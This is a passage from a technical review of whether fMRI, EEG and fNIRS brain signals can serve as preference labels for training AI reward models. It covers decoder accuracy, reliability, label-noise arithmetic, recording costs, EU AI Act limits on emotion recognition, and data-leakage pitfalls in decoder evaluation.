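The ventral striatum is a less reliable guide to value than the vmPFC. Some experiments cue people that they are about to play for a gain or to avoid a loss. Eleven such studies in the meta-analysis reported stronger responses to the worse prospect, and nine of them located the effect at the same spot in the right striatum. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* separated value from salience in 18 people waiting for rewards and punishments. Activity in the vmPFC varied significantly with value but not with salience, while activity in the ventral striatum varied with both to about the same degree. A rise in ventral striatal activity could therefore mean that a user is either looking forward to what an AI system will do next or dreading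 it.

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) showed value effects in 22 of 27 studies of people considering a choice, but in only 72 of 140 studies of people receiving an outcome. A rater choosing between two answers may therefore produce a more dependable signal than a user reading one.

Newer work looks at stricter measures of value. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, pooled only studies that used an auction in which participants state the most they would pay for an item and a price is then drawn at random. They buy at that price if it is no higher than their bid, so they gain nothing by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. An earlier conference abstract with the same title covers 24 such studies with 731 participants. It reports that activity in the ventral striatum on both sides and in several prefrontal areas increased with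 people's bids.

Most of this research used money or things people could consume or own. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* added environmental proposals to three more familiar kinds of goods. Across all four kinds, people's preferences correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, the vmPFC and part of the parietal cortex. But the value people put on the environmental proposals alone did not correlate with activity in the usual value regions. Signals from these regions may therefore not work well as feedback on an AI's written answers, because judging a written answer is probably more like weighing a policy proposal than evaluating a snack.

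An fMRI effect that appears in the same brain region across many studies can still be too weak to label a single event, as is also true of averaged EEG responses.

### Predicting choices from passive viewing

Smith and colleagues tested whether brain activity recorded while people merely looked at things could predict what they would later choose.

The researchers scanned 35 people who regularly ate snack foods and had not eaten for four hours, and excluded eight for moving their heads too much. Each participant saw pictures of 100 snacks three times, in random order. They learned only after leaving the scanner that they would be choosing between pairs of the snacks. But they knew from the start that they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of the foods, so they had a reason to care about what they saw. Someone looking at an AI system's output may have less reason to care.

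The decoder gave each snack a score, a weighted sum of the activity it had produced across the brain:

s(A) = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

Here A₁ is the response of the first voxel to snack A and w₁ is that voxel's weight. Apart from a constant, the predicted probability of choosing A over B was then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(A) − s(B)]))

Reward models for language models are commonly trained with the same formula, except that a neural network calculates the score from the text.

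The data had about 45,000 voxels and only 50 choices per person, so some set of weights could fit almost any set of choices perfectly. Smith and colleagues therefore used a method that sets most weights to zero, trained the decoder on 48 choices and tested it on the other two. They repeated this until they had predicted all 50.

In the 17 people included in this analysis, the average accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 44% to 76%. Nine people scored significantly above chance, with an average of 68%, but that average somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because it excludes everyone for whom the method failed. For those nine, the decoder's probabilities were informative but a little overconfident. They implied an accuracy of 73%, and each 10-percentage-point increase in predicted probability corresponded to an increase of about 8 points in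 the actual frequency.

This is good evidence that the brain responds to value even when nobody has asked for a choice, but the method is a very inefficient way to collect labels. The 300 viewings took 55 minutes, not counting breaks and attention checks, and the decoder predicted about 31 of 50 choices correctly, when guessing would get 25. The participants could have made the 50 choices with buttons in a few minutes.

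An earlier version of the test gave much higher accuracy, well above 80%, which the researchers thought was too good to be true. The first ten participants had chosen between 200 pairs drawn from the same 100 snacks, so most snacks appeared in both the training and the test data. Someone who picks crisps over nuts and nuts over raisins can be expected to pick crisps over raisins. With so many voxels, some will respond to just one snack by chance, and the decoder can use them to identify the snack and apply the rank learned in training. Smith and colleagues fixed this by putting each snack in only one pair. Developers who test a neural label likewise need to use outputs that did not appear in calibration.

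The decoder also became less accurate when it could use only the vmPFC and ventral striatum. Smith and colleagues explain that the signal from these regions is relatively noisy, and that attention and arousal, which affect many other areas, tend to go along with value. Relying on attention and arousal is fine for predicting snack choices, since hungry people probably pay more attention to food they like. It is riskier in a reward for an AI system, because a shocking or insulting sentence also attracts attention.

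Predictions of a group's average preferences were more accurate than predictions for individuals, because averaging removes some of the noise. Other researchers have tried to forecast markets from brain data on the same principle. But group averages reveal little about what a particular user wants.

### Emotion as a pattern across the brain

Researchers who study emotion also combine many voxels, because a region's average can hide useful information. Suppose two voxels respond to fear with 3 and 1, and to anger with 1 and 3. The average is 2 for both emotions, but subtracting the second response from the first gives +2 for fear and −2 for anger. A pattern classifier does the same with thousands of voxels, using the weights that best separate the labelled examples.

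*A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect* (Chang, Gianaros and colleagues, 2015) describes a pattern of this kind, trained to predict how bad people felt. Participants looked at unpleasant and neutral photographs and rated their negative emotion after each one. The researchers developed the pattern on 121 people and tested it on 61 others. It distinguished responses to the pictures people rated most negative from responses to those they rated least negative with 93.5% accuracy. No single region, including the amygdala, was necessary or sufficient for the prediction.

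That accuracy is much higher than Smith and colleagues achieved, but the task was easier because it compared the two ends of the rating scale and used responses averaged over several pictures. A rater comparing two decent chatbot answers would rarely feel such a large difference.

Chang and colleagues also tested the pattern on people experiencing painful heat. The pattern distinguished negative emotion from pain with 92% accuracy. They take this as evidence that it does not simply measure arousal or salience, since pain is also highly salient. But the photographs were all unpleasant or neutral, so the experiment does not show how the pattern would respond to something exciting and pleasant. In *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect*, Čeko, Kragel and colleagues (2022) tested a wider range of unpleasant experiences by exposing 55 people to painful heat,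 painful pressure, unpleasant sounds and unpleasant pictures. Some brain activity predicted negative feeling across all four types, and some predicted it for only one. A decoder calibrated on pictures could therefore learn a mixture of the two, and only the shared part would carry over to other material.

Other researchers have tried to tell specific emotions apart. Kragel and LaBar (2015), in *Multivariate neural biomarkers of emotional states are categorically distinct*, used films and music to make 32 people feel content, amused, surprised, afraid, angry, sad or neutral. A classifier identified the intended state from brain activity well above chance (one in seven), though it made many mistakes. The brain activity patterns also tracked what people said they felt, and differences in pleasantness and arousal alone could not explain them.

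Even a perfect emotion decoder would give imperfect feedback, because good responses can cause unpleasant emotions. A user who asks for a tragic story may like it because it makes them sad, and a good, honest medical explanation may frighten the user who asked for it.

### Are the patterns fingerprints?

In *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis Does Not Provide Evidence to Support the Existence of Basic Emotions*, Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett (2017) dispute a common interpretation of this research, that each emotion has a distinct pattern of brain activity. They argue that if fear had such a pattern, different studies should find similar patterns for it, but the published ones vary considerably. They also point out that a classifier's pattern is a statistical summary that need not occur in any actual case of fear, just as the average family may have 1.8 children although no real family does.

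The point about summaries seems right, because a classifier needs only some difference between the fear examples and the others, and different instances of fear can contribute different parts of that difference. The variation between studies is harder to interpret. Neighbouring and connected voxels carry much of the same information, so two classifiers can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights. It is better to test whether a pattern from one study predicts emotion in another.

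Some evidence suggests that patterns can pass such a test. In *Decoding spontaneous emotional states in the human brain* (2016), Kragel, Knodt and colleagues applied the patterns from the film and music experiment to people who were resting in a scanner. The decoded emotions were related to what people reported feeling at the time, and to differences in their mood and personality. This suggests that the patterns were not just detecting features of particular films or music, but it doesn't show that every instance of an emotion shares one neural signature.

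A neural label can work even if emotions have no neural fingerprints, because it only has to predict the relevant reaction in the situations where developers use it. But the objection affects what a developer can conclude from a high fear score. The score means that the activity resembles the fear examples more than the other examples in the training set. Concluding that the person is afraid is a reverse inference, and it is weaker when the person is doing something that the training set didn't include.

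### Would the same person give the same reading again?

A decoder calibrated in one session is useful later only if the brain responses it relies on are reasonably stable. Researchers often measure this with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In its simplest form it is

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

The ICC measures how well repeated scans reproduce the differences between people, with 1 meaning exactly and 0 meaning not at all.

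*What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) found that reliability was low. Its meta-analysis of 90 experiments with 1,008 participants gave an average ICC of 0.397. In two further datasets, in which 65 people had been scanned twice, ICCs for 11 common tasks ranged from 0.067 to 0.485 in the regions each task was supposed to activate. The paper concluded that such measures were not suitable for studying differences between individuals.

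Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021) replied in *Functional MRI Can Be Highly Reliable, but It Depends on What You Measure*. Elliott and colleagues had mostly assessed average responses in single regions. Kragel and colleagues argue that patterns trained across many voxels can be much more reliable, especially with enough data per person and a short gap between scans. Some of them had developed such patterns, so they had an interest in the answer, but later evidence partly supports them.

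Han, Ashar and colleagues (2022) studied a pattern that tracks physical pain, in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*.

| Time between measurements | Average trials per person | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | About 70 | 0.84 |
| 5 days | 30 | 0.74 |
| 1 month | 5 | 0.46 |

The longer gaps also had fewer trials, so the table can't show how much of the decline was due to time. Within a day, though, Han and colleagues found that reliability increased with the number of trials, and it took at least 60 trials to reach the level they call excellent.

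Measures based on single regions have not improved much. *Reliability and stability challenges in ABCD task fMRI data* (Kennedy, Harms and colleagues, 2022) analysed a large American study of children that included a reward task. In the regions that the tasks normally activate, stable differences between children accounted for only about 9% of the variance within a session and 7% between sessions. The figures may be better for adult raters, because children move more and their brains are still developing. They are still evidence against using the activity of one reward region directly as a score.

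The two sides of this debate partly answer different questions, because the ICC measures how well a scan ranks people, whereas a neural label has to rank outputs for one person. Suppose good outputs raise a signal by 1 unit on average, people's true responses vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2, which is poor. Yet nearly every measurement will correctly show a rise, because the average effect is five times the standard deviation of the error.

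A good neural label therefore doesn't require a high ICC. Nor is a high ICC enough, because someone's responses can be consistently strong or weak without distinguishing good outputs from bad ones. Developers would need to calibrate a decoder on one day and measure its accuracy for the same person on another, with new outputs. They would also have to test it on single responses, because the best reliability figures for fMRI come from averaging dozens of them.

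## How many noisy brain labels replace one clean label?

A decoder that is right 66% or 81% of the time can still produce useful labels, but a developer needs more of them than if the labels came from button presses. How many more depends mostly on whether the decoder's mistakes are random, because training on enough labels averages out random mistakes, but the trained system learns the systematic ones.

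### Why averaging works, and when it can't

While a person looks at an AI system's output, the brain also does many other things. The recording picks up all of them, along with blinks and muscle activity. A single recorded response is

x = s + e

where s is the response to the output and e is everything else. Suppose e has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Averaging N responses to the same event leaves s as it was, but the e's partly cancel, because some are positive and some negative. If they are independent, their sum has a variance of Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N, or a standard deviation of σ/√N. Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many responses, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

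In the earlier EEG example, the best cut-off sorted 54% of single responses correctly. Averaging about 60 responses would raise this to 78%, and averaging about 164 would raise it to 90%.

Averaging responses often reduces noise more slowly than it would if the noise were independent, because a loose electrode or a sleepy viewer affects many responses in a row. If the noise in any two responses has a correlation of ρ, N responses are equivalent to only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 100 responses are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and adding more never raises this above 20.

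Developers often can't average several brain responses to the same output, because each output is new and the user normally sees it once. Showing a chatbot's answer again doesn't produce the same response, because the reader already knows what it says. Developers can instead show the answer to several people, or train a reward model on one noisy label per output. A reward model trained on thousands of labels learns what the preferred outputs have in common, so random errors in the individual labels partly cancel out.

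### The price of random errors

Suppose 55% of raters prefer answers that include an example. Each label is +1 if the rater preferred the answer with the example and −1 otherwise. The clean labels then have mean m = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

A decoder now reproduces each label with probability p and reverses it with probability 1 − p. The mean of the neural labels is

p·m + (1 − p)·(−m) = (2p − 1)·m

At 66% accuracy, the mean label falls from 0.1 to 0.032, so a preference of 55 to 45 looks like one of 51.6 to 48.4. The labels are still +1 or −1, with a standard deviation close to 1, so the mean of n labels still has a standard error of about 1/√n. If clean labels have mean m and neural labels have accuracy p, the ratio of the mean to its standard error is about m√n for clean labels and (2p − 1)m√n for neural ones. The developer therefore needs 1/(2p − 1)² neural labels to match each clean one.

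| Decoder accuracy | 2p − 1 | Neural labels per clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.04 | 625 |
| 62% | 0.24 | 17.4 |
| 66% | 0.32 | 9.8 |
| 78% | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| 81% | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.6 |

Gherman and Zander's calibration scores are 66% for false statements and 78% for morally charged words, and 81% is the score of the best image-satisfaction decoder. At low accuracies, small differences greatly change the number of labels needed. The false-statement decoder's held-out score is 62%, which requires nearly twice as many labels as 66%. The 52% is the held-out score for moral agreement, and at exactly 50% no number of labels would be enough.

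The same factor appears in the theory of training language models. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They assumed that chance reverses each preference with probability ε, and proved that the trained model falls short of the best possible one by at most an amount proportional to

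1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n)

where n is the number of labels and d the number of adjustable parameters. Since ε is 1 − p, the first factor is 1/(2p − 1), and n has to grow by its square to keep the bound where it was. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, found the same factor for both DPO and RLHF. It also matches a lower bound from earlier work, so under these assumptions a cleverer algorithm can't avoid it in general.

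Chowdhury and colleagues' method also corrects for the flips. If L is the usual training loss, they replace it with

[(1 − ε)·L(label as recorded) − ε·L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

which, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on clean labels. In their experiments on film reviews and chatbot answers, this held up better than ordinary DPO when many labels were wrong. The correction restores the preference to its true size, but it magnifies the noise as well, so the developer still needs the extra labels.

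These estimates depend on the strong assumptions that errors are independent, equally likely in both directions and equally common for every output. Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that the flip rate is known, that the model has a simple log-linear form, and that its starting version already produces a good range of answers. For a large neural network, figures like 9.8 are therefore a guide rather than a guarantee. They are also slightly too low when preferences are strong, because clean labels then vary less. To measure a preference of 75 to 25 equally well, a developer would need 3.9 labels from a decoder that is 78% accurate for each clean label, instead of 3.2.

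### Errors that more data doesn't fix

Suppose people like half of the bright images and half of the dark ones, but the decoder reacts partly to brightness:

| | Liked images scored "satisfied" | Disliked images scored "satisfied" | All images scored "satisfied" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 88% | 32% | 60% | 78% |
| Dark | 68% | 12% | 40% | 78% |

The decoder is 78% accurate on both bright and dark images, so comparing its accuracy across the two groups doesn't reveal a problem. Yet bright images appear to be 20 percentage points more popular. The standard error of that gap is about 7 points with 100 labels per group and 0.7 with 10,000. More labels therefore make the reward model predict a false preference with more confidence, and the image generator learns to make brighter pictures. A decoder that reacts to surprise or emotional intensity would cause a similar bias.

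Zhou and colleagues analyse the worst case, in which an adversary inspects the data and chooses which labels to change. Their error bound has one term that shrinks as labels accumulate and another, dependent on the share of corrupted labels, that does not. A decoder's errors can also follow a pattern, even though no adversary chooses them.

Developers can correct such errors if they can work out which labels are likely to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) fits a model of how the chance of a flip depends on the item, and proves that with unlimited data the corrected training arrives at the same answer as clean labels. Its guarantee of fast convergence starts from a reward model that is already accurate. European Commission

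 guidelines on the EU's AI Act, quoting the Act itself, raise a related worry about emotion recognition in general: people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, so the errors can fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to labels that look unreliable. In its simulations, this method produced smaller errors than seven others, both when labels were flipped at random and when the flips depended on features of the answers. But the simulations tuned every method on clean validation data, so a developer using this method to correct a decoder's biases would still need some clean labels from people pressing buttons.

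### When bad outputs are rare

Calibration sets often contain equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, but a working AI system should mostly produce good ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad. The decoder flags 78% of bad outputs (its sensitivity, or recall) and does not flag 78% of good ones (its specificity). It therefore flags 78 bad outputs and 198 good ones (22% of 900), so only 28% of its 276 flags are correct.

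The alarms become less trustworthy as the AI system improves. If 1% of outputs are bad, about 3.5% of alarms are right. A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more bad outputs.

How much false alarms matter depends on how the developer uses the labels. A system that rewrites every output the viewer seems to dislike would rewrite 198 good outputs along with 78 bad ones. The same labels do less harm as a training reward, because bad outputs still trigger alarms about three and a half times as often as good ones, and training can pick up that difference over many examples.

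### What the recording would cost

Zhang and colleagues recorded 130 trials per person in a session of about 90 minutes. At 81% accuracy, matching 100,000 clean labels takes about 260,000 neural labels. Collecting them at that rate would take 2,000 sessions, or 3,000 hours of recording, roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

Even this total is probably too low. Participants rated each image twice, and the researchers dropped trials with inconsistent ratings, keeping a balanced set of 100 of the 130 prompt–image pairs. The 81% therefore applies to cases where people had a stable opinion. If each session yields only 100 usable labels, the total rises to 3,900 hours.

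Each trial lasted about 28 seconds, including the second rating, so a leaner experiment would be faster. If a trial took 12 seconds and nobody needed breaks or time to put on the cap, collecting 260,000 brain labels would take about 870 hours. Button presses at the same pace would supply 100,000 labels in about 330 hours. Unless the cap lets people judge outputs faster, using it will take longer than using buttons. The cap makes more sense for people who can't press buttons, or who would be wearing it while using the AI system anyway.

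fMRI is far more expensive. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *BWH Research Imaging Core (BRIC) User Fees* lists $720 to $1,145 an hour, depending on who is paying. The University of Pennsylvania's *Services and Rates* (2025) lists $750 for government-funded studies and $1,219 for outside organisations, and the University of Minnesota's *Resource Rates* start at $425 for internal users of a standard research scanner.

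Smith and colleagues' snack experiment had a decoder accuracy of 61.3%, at which about 20 neural choices would replace one clean choice. The experiment collected 50 choices per 55 minutes of scanning. At that rate, matching 100,000 clean choices would take about 36,000 scanner hours and cost $15 million to $44 million. Reusing each snack in several comparisons would reduce the cost, but those comparisons would share measurement errors.

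### Button presses are noisy too

People often disagree about which output is better. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law than on the arts. *TaP* (2025) found nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 samples, above the more usual 60% to 75%, and more than 90% agreement between language models.

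People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time, or 59% when their original preference had been slight.

It is tempting to conclude that an 81% decoder beats a human rater, but these percentages measure different things. The decoder's 81% is its agreement with the button that the same person pressed moments later. If two raters each report the right answer with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

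a = q² + (1 − q)²

which rearranges to 2q − 1 = √(2a − 1). Agreement of 71.4% therefore corresponds to an accuracy of about 83% for each rater, and the 68% to an accuracy of 80%. This treats every disagreement as an error, although some surely reflect real differences in taste, or a change of mind.

When a decoder copies a noisy button press, the two sets of errors combine. A press that is 80% accurate shrinks the preference by a factor of 0.6, and the decoder shrinks it again by 0.62, leaving 0.37. The neural label is 69% accurate, and it takes about 7.2 of them to replace one ideal label, compared with 2.8 button presses. Replacing one button press still takes 2.6 neural labels, so human inconsistency doesn't make the decoder compare any better with button presses. That would change only if the brain signal contained information about the preference that the button press missed.

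### Pooling several people's signals

Recording several people looking at the same thing can also reduce the noise. In *Brainsourcing*, Davis, Kangassalo and colleagues recorded the EEG of 30 people as they looked at faces, and combined the responses to label features such as hair colour, age and smiling. The combined labels had a higher F1 score than those from one person. One of the researchers told Digital Trends (2020) that a single participant's mind may wander, while in a group someone is likely to be paying attention.

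Researchers can combine several people's EEG before or after decoding it. *Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting* explains that averaging the raw EEG works when people's responses have similar timing. If one person's peak comes 50 ms after another's, averaging blurs them. Researchers can instead use a separate decoder for each person and combine the results. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*, a review, reports that this is often best, especially when they combine the decoders' scores instead of their yes-or-no answers. One study it cites, *A Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Improving Human Performance* (Wang and Jung, 2011), compared three ways of combining EEG from 20 people planning movements.

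If five people's decoders are each 66% accurate and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If each decoder is 78% accurate, the vote is right 93% of the time. Voting helps when the system has to act on one particular output, such as when it decides whether to withdraw an answer.

For training a reward model, though, pooling can waste labels. Five votes that are each 66% accurate produce one label that is 78% accurate, and it takes 3.2 of those labels, or 16 recordings, to replace one clean label. If the five people had each looked at a different output, 9.8 recordings would have been enough. When preferences are weak and new outputs are easy to generate, it is usually better to have raters look at different outputs.

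Pooling also works best when the question has a right answer. Everyone looking at a face should agree about its hair colour, but people who disagree about an essay may want different things, and a vote would hide that. Pooling does not remove shared errors either. If a bright image produces a stronger response in every viewer, every viewer's decoder will make the same mistake.

### May a company record its raters?

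In the EU, the law may be a bigger obstacle than noise in the brain labels. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

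*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* suggest that the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work covers paid raters who wear EEG caps. The guidelines name EEG as a source of biometric data and repeat the Act's list of example emotions, which includes satisfaction. They define a workplace as any physical or virtual space where people do assigned tasks, whether as employees, contractors, trainees or volunteers. A company that pays people to look at images and decodes whether they are satisfied seems to meet every condition of the ban, which has no exception for consent.

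The guidelines aren't binding, however, and each case needs its own assessment, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The definition of biometric data is also disputed. EU data protection law requires that the data can be used to identify the person, but the AI Act's own definition doesn't. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Act also calls for the two definitions to be read together. If the data protection definition applied, a decoder that can't identify its wearer might fall outside the ban.

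A decoder for error-related potentials is harder to classify, because noticing a robot's mistake isn't obviously an emotion. But the Act lists surprise as an emotion, and Santalu notes in *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act* that the guidelines also count attention and interest as emotions, but fatigue as a physical state. A company might therefore be allowed to use EEG to check whether its raters are tired, but not whether they are interested.

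University experiments carry less legal risk. The Act exempts AI systems that exist solely for scientific research, and also research and development on a system before it reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company might claim the second exemption for an unreleased chatbot, but that exemption probably wouldn't cover a decoder the company already uses routinely on its workers, because the decoder is a separate AI system.

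The ban doesn't apply to customers who use a headset at home. The Act treats emotion recognition there as high-risk and requires transparency, and data protection law also applies. A developer in the EU may therefore find it easier to collect neural labels from volunteers in a university laboratory, or from its own customers, than from the people it pays to rate outputs.

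## Do decoders work on new people and new tasks?

A decoder is usually less accurate when the person, session or task differs from those in its calibration data. The measured drop depends on how researchers divide their recordings into training and test data.

### Why calibration is personal

The same reaction can look different in two people's EEG. The cortex folds differently in each brain, so a group of neurons that faces the scalp in one person may face sideways in another. Thicker skulls also weaken the signal more, and the electrode cap sits differently on each head.

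Recordings change within one person too. The gel dries, the wearer gets tired, and the electrodes shift when someone takes the cap off and puts it back on. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) warns that trials recorded close together share slow drifts, the same electrode contact and the same background brain state. A decoder may rely on these shared features without anyone noticing, then fail on the next day's recordings.

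Researchers therefore tend to calibrate the decoder for each person, and often for each session. In Zander and colleagues' experiment, each participant watched 600 cursor moves before the decoder could steer the cursor. A decoder that worked on new people without calibration would save this time.

### What the test leaves unchanged

| Test data | What the decoder already knows | What a good score suggests |
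|---|---|---|
| Random trials from the same recording | The person, session and task, and often the moments just before and after | Something in the recording goes with the label |
| A later session | The person and the task | The decoder will still work tomorrow |
| A new person | The task, and often the same pictures or films | A new user could skip calibration |
| New outputs | The task, and sometimes the person | The decoder isn't just recognising particular outputs |
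| A new task | Sometimes the person | The decoder detects something general, such as noticing an error |

Random splits usually give the highest accuracy, but the size of the advantage varies. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) compares random splits with splits by session, run or block in three datasets. Random splits raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, with a range of −1.9 to +4.0. The effect can be far larger in emotion decoding. In *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, Xu and Plataniotis (2026) cite a study in which accuracy on one dataset ranged from roughly 50% to 90% depending only on how the data were split. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025), which compares more than 100,000 trained models, recommends keeping each person's data on one side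 of the split unless the decoder is only meant for people whose data it was trained on.

### Watching an agent fail

Santaniello and colleagues ran several of these tests with fNIRS. They recorded 25 people and analysed data from 23. Each participant watched or steered an agent in three or four of six conditions, for two to five minutes per condition. The agent was a robot arm placing a block, a spacecraft landing on the moon, or the bird in Flappy Bird.

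In the watching conditions, the agent started by playing well. The program could later switch it into a failing mode for the rest of the episode. A failing robot either moved smoothly to the wrong place or jerked about and dropped the block. The table gives F1 scores for telling good performance from bad, with chance at 0.50.

| Condition | People in the training data | New people | New people after brief calibration |
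|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Robot, steering | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Lunar lander, watching | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Lunar lander, steering | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Flappy Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Flappy Bird, steering | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

On new people, the decoders averaged an F1 of 0.49, no better than guessing. F1 drops when a decoder gives one answer too often, so scores below 0.50 don't mean the decoders learned the opposite of the right answer. Decoders trained on a single person averaged 0.79 on that person, but none worked on anyone else.

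For the last column, the researchers trained the decoder further on 20% of the new person's data. They report relative gains in score of 17% for two levels of performance and 41% for three. The averages in their table rise from 0.49 to 0.55 for two levels, which is closer to 13%, and from 0.29 to 0.41 for three, where chance is 0.33.

The researchers also trained models to predict how far each action was from what ten near-optimal agents would have done. They measured success with R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. Always predicting the average gives an R² of 0. On people whose data they were trained on, the models averaged 0.77 for watching and 0.81 for steering, but they failed on new people. The only published figures for new people are for steering the lunar lander, where R² was 0.01 without any of the new person's data and 0.23 after training on 30% of it.

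Overlapping data may have inflated the scores on familiar people. The decoder worked on windows of five to seven seconds, with a new window starting every one or two seconds. If six-second windows start every second, neighbouring windows share five of their six seconds. If a random 60% of the windows then go into the training set, a test window has an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) of having at least one immediate neighbour there. The decoder can then score well by recognising almost the same piece of recording.

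Santaniello and colleagues used 60% of their data for training and 20% each for testing and validation, but don't say whether they kept each episode's windows together, so leakage is possible but unconfirmed. The regression results make it more plausible, because predicting the exact size of an error should be harder than telling good from bad. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the project, found that random forests and k-nearest neighbours generally did best at regression. K-nearest neighbours predicts by averaging the most similar training examples, so near-duplicates would help it a lot.

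Scores may therefore have fallen from 0.72 to 0.54 both because people's brains differ and because holding out a whole person removes any overlap between training and test data. Testing on whole held-out episodes from people in the training set would separate these causes. The calibration gains need the same check, since the calibration and test windows came from the same person's recording.

The labels are a separate problem because they marked the agent's programmed failures, not the observer's opinion. Every window after a failure began counted as bad, even if the viewer hadn't noticed it yet or wasn't paying attention. Participants described watching the lander and Flappy Bird as boring. A perfect score would have shown that the headband could detect programmed failures, which is useful for testing the method but isn't evidence that the decoder had detected disapproval.

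### A decoder that tells the time

Slow drift can produce high accuracy by itself. In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a decoder could tell which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at from about half a second of EEG. Its accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Six people had each seen the pictures in blocks, 50 of one kind and then 50 of the next. The researchers trained the decoder on some trials from each block and tested it on others from the same block.

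Li, Johansen and colleagues argued in *Training on the test set?* (2018) that the decoder had learned to recognise the blocks. Some classifiers reached over 90% accuracy from a single millisecond of EEG, taken at a random moment while the picture was on screen, although a brain response to a picture takes much longer. Filtering out slow fluctuations cut the original decoder's accuracy from about 93% to 32%.

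Li and colleagues also repeated the experiment with one person, showing the pictures once in blocks and once in random order. With random order, accuracy fell to chance. They then relabelled the randomly ordered trials by when they occurred, so that all trials in a block shared a label even though the pictures showed different kinds of object. Accuracy rose to about the level of the original study. This is the most convincing part of the critique, because the decoder succeeded without any consistent difference between the pictures with different labels.

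Another of their tests gives weaker evidence. They split the original data so that no block appeared in both training and test sets, and accuracy again fell to chance. But each person had seen each kind of object in only one block, so the decoder had to learn that kind from other people's brain recordings. It might have failed for that reason alone.

The original team, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, disagreed in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They blamed the strong drift on Li and colleagues' unusually long recording sessions and argued that their own shorter experiment didn't have this problem. Earlier that year, Li's group had argued in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020) that a decoder can infer elapsed time from EEG and use it whenever the label depends on it. Recording a second session doesn't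 remove the problem if both sessions use blocks in the same order.

Session length may well affect the amount of drift, but the critics have the better case, because the block design can't show how much of the accuracy came from the pictures, as a random order could have. Developers who use neural labels should mix good and bad outputs at random during calibration. They should be especially careful when labeling an AI system's outputs as it learns, because the early outputs will mostly be bad and the later ones mostly good. A decoder trained on such a session could do well just by detecting how tired the viewer was.

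### Recognising the film instead of the feeling

Random order doesn't help if the decoder can recognise the output itself. In SEED, a popular dataset for emotion decoding, 15 people watched 15 film clips meant to make them feel positive, neutral or negative. Some published decoders score above 90% on people they weren't trained on. But everyone watches the same clips and each clip has one fixed label, so a decoder that recognises the clip can give the right label without detecting the emotion.

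Xu and Plataniotis tested three published decoders on SEED and on FACED, a dataset of 123 people and 28 clips. They could identify the clip from the decoders' internal representations 6 to 15 times as often as chance. They then retrained the final stage of each decoder and compared how well the decoder worked on new people watching familiar clips and on new people watching new clips.

This comparison needed a correction because each method's published score comes from whichever version of its decoder did best on the test data. Choosing the version this way raises the score even if the decoder has learned nothing. Xu and Plataniotis measured this effect by also training on scrambled labels. The table shows balanced accuracy for telling positive clips from negative ones in FACED, where chance would normally be 50%.

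| Decoder | New people, familiar clips | New people, new clips | New people, new clips, after training on scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

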